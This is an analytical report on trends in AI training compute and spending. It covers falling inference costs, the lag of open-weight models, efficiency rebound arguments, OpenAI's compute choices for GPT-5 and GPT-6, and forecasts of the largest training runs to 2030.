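The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

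This rate describes the price of running models, so it also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and lower profit margins. The cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before its competitors catch up. Estimates vary widely by method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites rates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

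Competitors do catch up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the scores of proprietary ones. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind in November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but the gap had grown to 93 days.

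Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka notes that proprietary developers may also have stronger models they haven't released.

On the same trends as before, a developer four months behind the leaders would need a little over 40% of their compute, so a short lag does not show that a small amount of compute is enough. Open-weight models have also grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

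The leaders' spending can still be worthwhile even if others soon match their models. The newsletter Interconnects points out that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If customers pay most for a new ability in its first few months, a company can profit from being first.

### Why efficiency can increase spending

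The main reply to the DeepSeek argument is that better methods make compute more valuable, so companies buy more of it. Epoch AI made this case a few weeks after R1 came out. It accepts that efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but points out that it also lets the leaders get a better model from their largest run. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, mainly helps followers, but DeepSeek-V3's techniques should improve the largest models too. Lu similarly regards DeepSeek-V3 as a response to the rising cost of scaling, not an exception to it.

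Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended continued demand for chips by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it. Epoch AI agrees with his conclusion but finds the analogy misleading. Whether efficiency raises or lowers spending depends on the market. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, for example, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly saved fuel.

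A small model shows what it depends on. Suppose a company's revenue is k(EC)^a, where C is the compute it buys, E is algorithmic efficiency, k is a constant and a is between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of compute then earns less than the one before. If a unit costs p, the company keeps buying until the last unit earns exactly p:

a × k × E^a × C^(a−1) = p

Solving for C shows that the best amount of compute grows in proportion to E^(a/(1−a)). The table gives the effect of doubling efficiency.

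| What the company wants | Compute after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Most profit, a = 0.25 | 1.26× |
| Most profit, a = 0.5 | 2× |
| Most profit, a = 0.75 | 8× |
| A fixed capability | 0.5× |

In the last row, the company needs a certain value of EC and has no use for more, so it takes the whole gain as a saving. The DeepSeek argument assumes that AI companies are in this position.

However, the formula favours the reply because its revenue never levels off. Suppose instead that revenue, in billions of dollars, is 100x/(1 + x), where x is EC and a unit of compute costs $1 billion. Revenue can then approach $100 billion but never reach it. As efficiency improves, the company's most profitable compute budget rises to $25 billion, when revenue is $50 billion, and then falls to about $19 billion by the time revenue reaches $75 billion. The same improvement in efficiency can therefore raise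 spending in a young market and lower it in a mature one.

Something like this happened with computers. As computing became cheaper, US spending on it rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that by then consumers may have had most of the computing they wanted. It expects AI spending to avoid such a decline if AI can automate a large share of human work, but allows that spending would fall if AI stalled at the level of a chatbot.

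### What developers did after DeepSeek

The prediction that companies would buy fewer chips was wrong. The four big technology companies raised their capital spending by about two-thirds in 2025 and expected to double it in 2026. The largest known training run also grew with xAI's Grok 4, released half a year after R1. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor and relied more on post-training, but the company's total computing capacity kept growing.

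This is good evidence that the leading developers were not aiming for a fixed capability. Epoch AI goes further and argues that efficiency does not reduce spending, because both have risen for a decade. That record does show that spending doesn't always fall when efficiency rises. But companies might have spent even more if algorithms had improved more slowly, and they had ordered much of their 2025 equipment before R1 came out.

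The rebound could in principle explain all the growth in training costs. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips offer 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, each dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute as a year earlier. For spending to grow 3.5-fold a year in the first model, a would have to be about 0.46. Doubling effective compute would then raise revenue by 37%. That is not absurd, but company accounts don't show the actual increase.

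### Can small budgets catch up?

If efficiency keeps improving for everyone, a developer with a small budget may eventually do nearly as well as the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. They then calculate each developer's reducible loss using a scaling law, in which that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.155.

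| Years since they spent the same | Leader's budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years. After that, the leader has little reducible loss left, while the meek developer still has plenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much for an advantage less than half as large as it once was. With an older estimate of the scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

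The evidence is mixed. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best have come much closer to the best models overall. But when the paper uses the number of parameters as a rough guide to training compute, the gap seems constant or growing. The model also assumes that small and large training runs gain equally from better algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, and it covers only predicting a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, could teach skills that the text does not contain.

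*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up paper, shows that the answer also depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, models trained on small budgets always catch up in the long run. If it has no limit, they generally catch up only when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

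Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Halving that chance takes about 90 times as much compute under the Chinchilla scaling law. The model's success rate on a ten-step task would rise from 90% to 95%, which many customers would hardly notice. But the longest task it could complete half the time would grow from about 69 steps to 138. Customers with long tasks may therefore have a very good reason to pay for the extra compute, even though those with short tasks have little reason to.

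Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that open and closed models could both handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The best closed models could also do tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open models would reach about four months later.

Fogelson's team also considers contracts that go to whichever model is best. A developer with a tiny advantage may win all of this business, so it can be worth paying for compute that barely improves the model. The team concludes that the commercial case for ever-larger training runs depends on which kinds of performance companies can charge for.

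### How much compute do innovations need?

If discovering efficient methods takes little compute, a developer might stop competing for chips and concentrate on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers had used.

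Many of the innovations took very little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one eighty-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some still required a lot of hardware to test. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible if each researcher had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

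However, the compute used in experiments has been rising. Among innovations that required a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4). On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would require about 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI. Leaving out the larger tests matters most if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because an algorithm that greatly improves large models may look unremarkable in small ones. Researchers could invent such an algorithm with little compute and still need a lot to find out how well it works. However, Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for different kinds of innovation.

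### Efficiency in a race

In the contest model described earlier, two equal firms each spend $25 billion competing for a $100 billion prize. Suppose one of them discovers a method that makes its compute ten times as effective and keeps it secret. Each firm then does best to spend about $8.3 billion, because the weaker firm has little chance of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to spend much to beat it. If the method becomes public, as DeepSeek's did, the firms are equal again and each goes back to spending $25 billion.

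The claim that the extra compute is unnecessary is strongest if developers are in an arms race. If a new architecture needed only a tenth of the compute, two racing firms could both cut their compute by nine-tenths and still have equally good models and the same chances of winning. But neither could safely make the cut alone. In a race, then, developers could keep spending on compute even if much of it is wasted, and a competitor's cheap model would give them no reason to buy fewer chips.

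On the returns reading, by contrast, a developer buys more compute after an efficiency gain because it can now sell something better, and it would do so even without a rival. This explanation requires customers who will keep paying for improvement. In the simple contest, a shared gain in efficiency leaves spending unchanged, so the race reading can explain why spending has risen so quickly since DeepSeek-V3 only if the prize has grown or finance has become easier. The returns reading has a modest advantage here because, under it, efficiency gains can explain part of the rise.

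On the view that compute growth is a stable law, R1 was a poor reason to expect the growth to stop, because it had already continued through a decade of large efficiency gains. But those gains also make training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Even if compute kept growing at exactly the same rate, a forecaster would still have to estimate how much algorithms will improve.

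## Why did OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5?

Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the newer model very likely used less compute. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise by about 80% that year, but the company still had to choose how to use its chips, and Epoch AI thinks a new training method and pressure from rivals both favoured a smaller run.

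### What OpenAI disclosed and what others inferred

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but there is some evidence for GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so "we had to go to multicluster training". Epoch AI inferred from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

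The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 30–40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the run used 2.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This agrees with the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶, which is about ten times GPT-4's compute. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost around $400 million. These figures are too low if clusters elsewhere did much of the training.

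The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker, because Epoch AI ranks its training compute below GPT-4.5's without giving a numerical estimate. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments. There is also no settled way to count a large model's compute when it writes training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, part of its compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

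### One stock of chips with several uses

A developer can use its chips for pre-training, post-training, experiments or serving users. Press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 indicate roughly how it divided its chips among these uses that year.

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion | Reported |
| Research | $2 billion | Assumed by Epoch AI from a reported $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years" |
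| Serving users | $1.8 billion | Reported |

The figures include forecasts for the last quarter. Epoch AI adds training and research together, for a total of $5 billion, because it is unclear how OpenAI separated them. GPT-4.5's $400 million would be about 8% of that total. Even the most expensive combination in Epoch AI's ranges, about $1.2 billion, would be less than a quarter of it. Most of the rest went to experiments.

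Experiments take so much compute partly because a mistake in a large run is expensive. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to the big run. The article also reports Josh You of Epoch AI's calculation of what a larger run would have displaced.

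If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier generations, pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to You's estimates, this would have needed at least 200,000 chips for about three months, and OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which would leave 280,000 chips for everything else. The run would have occupied more than 70% of those, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

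OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the same problem a year later in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz. He said that allocating compute was becoming more painful, and that OpenAI did not have enough even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on them.

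### How a little post-training replaced a lot of pre-training

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, a new form of post-training began to produce "reasoning models". In this training, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the model learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

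Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. The first two rows below illustrate this with Epoch AI's round numbers. The other rows show what happens if post-training then grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites.

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
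| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
| Four months later | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Eight months later | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million |

Epoch AI also thinks that tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In the second row, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $40 million for pre-training, so a developer with a limited number of chips would start with post-training. By the third row, post-training is no longer cheaper to triple. Developers expected this. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2025 that they could keep expanding post-training at the current rate for only one or two years.

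The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that Epoch AI based on limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The methods also move some of the compute from training to serving, because a model that reasons at length produces many more tokens for each answer. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, expects this to favour larger models eventually, since a more capable model can reach the answer in fewer tokens.

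### Why OpenAI did not post-train GPT-4.5 in this way

Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI probably couldn't apply the new methods to the larger model, GPT-4.5, in time. Developers were still learning how to scale up this kind of training, which took a lot of trial and error. Each trial requires the model to produce many long attempts, and a larger model produces them more slowly and at greater cost. People also have to design and collect good problems and ways to check the answers.

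GPT-4.5's prices give some idea of how much more it cost to run than GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood notes was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. At those prices, an experiment that generated a billion tokens would cost $150,000 with GPT-4.5 and $15,000 with GPT-4o. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, but the ratio may have been similar.

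OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to serve. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

Timing made the choice harder. If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI started training GPT-4.5 about four months before reasoning methods became widely known, and finished at about the time they did. GPT-4.5 scored worse than OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. A month and a half after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

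GPT-4.5 seems to have improved about as much as its compute implied, although Lockwood calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". A post by tmychow uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released over eight months in 2024 and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, the estimate predicts scores no better than GPT-4.5 achieved. This is a rough test, because it projects a trend in Meta's models well beyond the largest of them and applies it to OpenAI's. The problem with GPT-4.5 was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get a bigger improvement.

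### Rivals' coding models and a late GPT-5

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's hurry to competition. Anthropic's models had consistently beaten OpenAI's at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue. You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as a disaster. People had also been expecting GPT-5 since at least November 2023, and Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was itself an attempt to build it.

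These are outsiders' inferences about OpenAI's motives, but Brockman later confirmed part of the story. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had always done well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies use, and "that is something that we were behind on". Around mid-2025, OpenAI made the problem a priority and set up a team to collect data and build training environments that resembled real software work. This is post-training work, so at least one of OpenAI's responses to a rival's lead did not depend on a larger pre-training run.

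He said that a company should never fixate on its competitors, and he did not say that competition determined the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI's claim that OpenAI would have trained a larger model given more time is still an inference.

### The largest run and the best model

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI finds that most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A threefold increase over that period is only about 1.55-fold a year, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. (Most of these developers didn't disclose their compute, so the limit of three is itself based on estimates.)

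Other developers often carried out the largest training runs. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat competitors' best models. xAI's Grok 4 used about 25 times GPT-4's compute, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, who had earlier forecast a shift towards better algorithms, told Transformer that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," and thought xAI had tried to force a result by spending money.

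The record for training compute kept rising in the summer of 2025, even though OpenAI had chosen a smaller run, because xAI had chosen a larger one a month earlier. The compute trend is therefore more stable than any one developer's plans, but a forecast of the largest run may be of little use in predicting how much compute the best model will use.

### Did GPT-6 return to larger runs?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected post-training to require more compute, and OpenAI was about to get many more chips. It said a shortage of good training data or environments could prevent this increase.

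OpenAI went back to pre-training before GPT-6. Brockman described a forthcoming model, codenamed Spud, as a newly pre-trained base that drew on about two years of research. Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.5. Brockman argued that better pre-training makes every later stage easier because a more capable model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes. But he added that "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could", since OpenAI also has to run the model during reinforcement learning and for its customers.

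GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI said it was its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said it was the first model the company had pre-trained on more than 100,000 chips (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are about two and a half times as fast as the H100s used for GPT-4.5.

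OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run lasted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or design, though he said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. The table shows how long 100,000 of these chips would take to reach various training compute totals at 40% of their top speed.

| Target | FLOP | Days with 16-bit arithmetic | Days with 8-bit arithmetic |
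|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58 | 29 |
| Transformer's figure for a GPT-5 on the old pattern | 10²⁷ | 116 | 58 |
| Four- to fivefold annual growth from Gemini Ultra to September 2026 | 2.3–4.2 × 10²⁷ | 260–480 | 130–240 |

Astra's chips could have passed GPT-4.5's total in under a month, so Epoch AI's prediction was almost certainly right. It is much less clear whether the run was large enough to return to the long-term trend, which would have required at least four months of 8-bit arithmetic or considerably more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI has certainly not returned to its old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Continuing that pattern from GPT-4 would put GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take these chips about 60 years at 16-bit precision.

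One informal online estimate, higher than most, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and suggests that GPT-5.5 may have used as much. If the estimate is right, You's forecast that nobody would complete a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 was too cautious.

### How competition can make a run smaller

A strong rival can lead a company to train a smaller model, although a simple arms-race account would predict a larger one. Suppose a company can release a small model now that will earn $500 million a month, or spend a year on a larger one that will earn $700 million a month. During that year, it would have only its old model to sell.

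Over two years, the small model earns $12 billion. If the company has no rivals, its old model might earn $400 million a month while the company waits for the larger model. Waiting then brings in $13.2 billion in total, more than releasing the small model. If rivals take customers from the old model and cut its revenue to $200 million a month, the total falls to $10.8 billion. In that case the company earns more by releasing the small model immediately, provided that model is good enough to keep its customers.

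If Epoch AI is right, competition led OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. But a company without rivals might have made the same choice, because new methods offered the same performance for about a tenth of the training cost.

A developer that wants the highest return will put each chip where it adds most, and in 2025 that was probably post-training and experiments. GPT-5 would therefore fit the returns reading, unless that reading means that a developer always uses more compute for its next flagship. The race reading can also explain GPT-5 if developers compete with their total compute and divide it as business requires. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, which fits either reading.

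Competition was at least as strong when OpenAI returned to a larger training run. Axios notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. But by then OpenAI had far more chips, and it had probably already made the easiest gains from post-training.

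## What does each reading predict for training compute up to 2030?

The largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the record grows fivefold a year, it will reach about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030, or 7,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimated in its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by then. That is about one-seventeenth of the fivefold projection and allows growth of only about threefold a year.

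Epoch AI's overview of AI trends, updated in November 2026, describes the trends as likely to continue through 2030 but gives no new ceiling for training compute. If those trends include the fivefold growth in training compute, the 2024 ceiling was far too low.

| Assumption, starting from Grok 4 | End of 2026 (FLOP) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth a year | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |
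| Fourfold | 4 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| Threefold | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Fivefold to the end of 2028, then constant spending | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Constant spending from the start | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |

(With constant spending, compute grows 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar.)

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, bases its forecast on hardware rather than past training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would be 160 times the computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. The post forecasts training runs of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the 2026 system and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on its 2028 successor, which would cost $140 billion. Continuing at the same pace would require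 a $770 billion system in 2030, which the post describes as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

A developer that ran its chips for six months at 40% of their top 8-bit speed would need the equivalent of 16 million H100s to reach the lower figure for 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025. It would need 280 million to reach the higher figure, 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the prices above keep falling 1.4-fold a year, the smaller system would cost around $90 billion and the larger one $1.6 trillion.

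Text could also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very sparse mixture of experts learns most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active parameter, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating text around five times works nearly as well as finding new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helps somewhat, but neither closes a 35-fold gap. A developer could still spend the compute on video or reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text would limit training on text more than the total size of a run.

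### Larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because bigger investments take longer to show results. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for part of it, see how the resulting models sell, and then decide on the next part. (When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.) The time from planning a project to releasing its model then determines how fast compute grows, and that time depends on what the developer has to buy or build.

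| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

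Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the longer waits it would take until around 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold step would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the projects grow. The estimate is rough, and later in the same article Epoch AI treats eight months per tenfold increase as the main case and four months as plausible.

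The argument applies to a developer's total compute, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought developers could give training a larger share of their chips and so keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, a period that is now ending.

Developers can also build data centres faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took about two years. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments can clear obstacles, and robots or AI-designed projects might eventually shorten construction further. Spending has also grown faster than the forecast assumed. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend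 $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Data centers take so long to build that most of the sites that will matter in early 2028 are already under way. Epoch AI lists the largest, with Meta's Hyperion at the top. If Meta used the entire site for one four-month run with 8-bit arithmetic, it could reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by May 2028. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would require 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, and fivefold growth almost 5 × 10²⁸. The trend is therefore still physically possible for another year and a half, though only just at a single site.

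Growth after that looks harder. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre would rise about 2.2-fold a year from xAI's Colossus 2, now equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, to Hyperion in January 2028, compared with 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Training compute could still grow faster than this, because companies may announce more sites or finish them early, and a developer can spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

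### Running out of other people's chips

Leading developers have been able to increase their computing power faster than the chip industry increased supply because most AI chips were being used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Including xAI and Google's and Meta's AI labs, the total was probably still under half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and companies running open-weight models used much of the rest.

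The leaders can use up that margin. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and increase it fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years, passing 80% in five, and reaching 100% in the summer of 2031. If the world total instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, their share would reach 100% by mid-2029. If all five leading developers, starting with nearly half of the world's compute, tried to grow fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, their combined share would reach 100% around the middle of 2028.

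In practice, growth would slow before then, because the other users would not give up all their chips. Once the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry's capital expenditure to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49), since chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year. Capital expenditure would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030.

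Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. This is possible, since an AI that could do much of the world's work would earn far more than today's products. But extrapolating the compute trend to 2030 then requires forecasting the whole economy. Without that acceleration, Epoch AI expects compute to grow more slowly but not to stop growing suddenly, because developers would still get better chips each year and could train new models on the chips they already had.

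### From readings to forecasts

On the law reading, the largest run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year until it hits a physical limit, regardless of who is ahead or what happens to any one company's finances. This forecast is the easiest to test. It implies a record of 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2028. Allowing for the usual unevenness in growth, a record below 10²⁸ would count strongly against the reading, unless developers were hiding larger runs. So would a slowdown while chips stood idle, but not a slowdown in 2029 because the leaders had run out of chips, since defenders of the reading can name that limit in advance.

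On the returns reading, compute follows the revenue that developers expect. If developers spend a constant share of revenue on training, fivefold annual growth in compute requires revenue to grow about 3.4-fold a year, with better chips supplying the rest. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than that. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. At 3.4-fold growth, that rate would reach almost $12 trillion by the end of 2030, about a tenth of the world economy. If revenue instead doubled each year, it would reach $1.3 trillion, and training compute would grow threefold a year, reaching about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The most natural forecast on this reading, without an economic transformation, is therefore close to Epoch AI's 2024 figure, though for a different reason. Even this forecast is generous, because very few companies have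 ever come near a trillion dollars of revenue.

The race reading is harder to turn into a number, because the growth rate depends on how the competition develops. In the earlier example, two companies would each spend $10 billion alone and add 50 cents for every dollar the other spends, so both settle at $20 billion. If lenders become cautious and each company would spend only $6 billion alone, both settle at $12 billion, so competition doubles the cut from $4 billion each to $8 billion. If one company instead leaves the market, the other drops from $20 billion to $10 billion.

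In a race for a single prize, by contrast, mergers and failures could push the largest run up for a while and then bring it down suddenly. In the contest model, going from five equal firms to two raises each survivor's budget from $16 billion to $25 billion, because each then has a better chance of winning. Spending collapses only when the last rival leaves, because the remaining firm then has almost no reason to spend. Anyone using the race reading to forecast compute therefore has to specify whether developers are matching each other's budgets or competing for a prize.

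### If the money stops growing

Spending could stop growing because revenue disappoints, lenders withdraw or a large developer fails. The BIS working paper suggests that rivalry makes such a bust more likely. Spending would fall suddenly under the race reading, because a bust would shrink the expected prize, cut off finance and remove rivals at about the same time.

A collapse in spending would have a milder effect on compute, because the chips already bought would keep working. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples in 2026, from 16 million to 48 million H100-equivalents, and annual spending on new chips then stays constant. If no chips wear out, the stock still doubles in 2027 and grows about 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029. If spending instead halves in 2027, the stock grows by half that year. Chip rental prices would probably fall too, so a surviving developer with cash could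 afford a larger training run than before. The largest run would shrink only if the survivors had no money or used the chips to serve paying customers.

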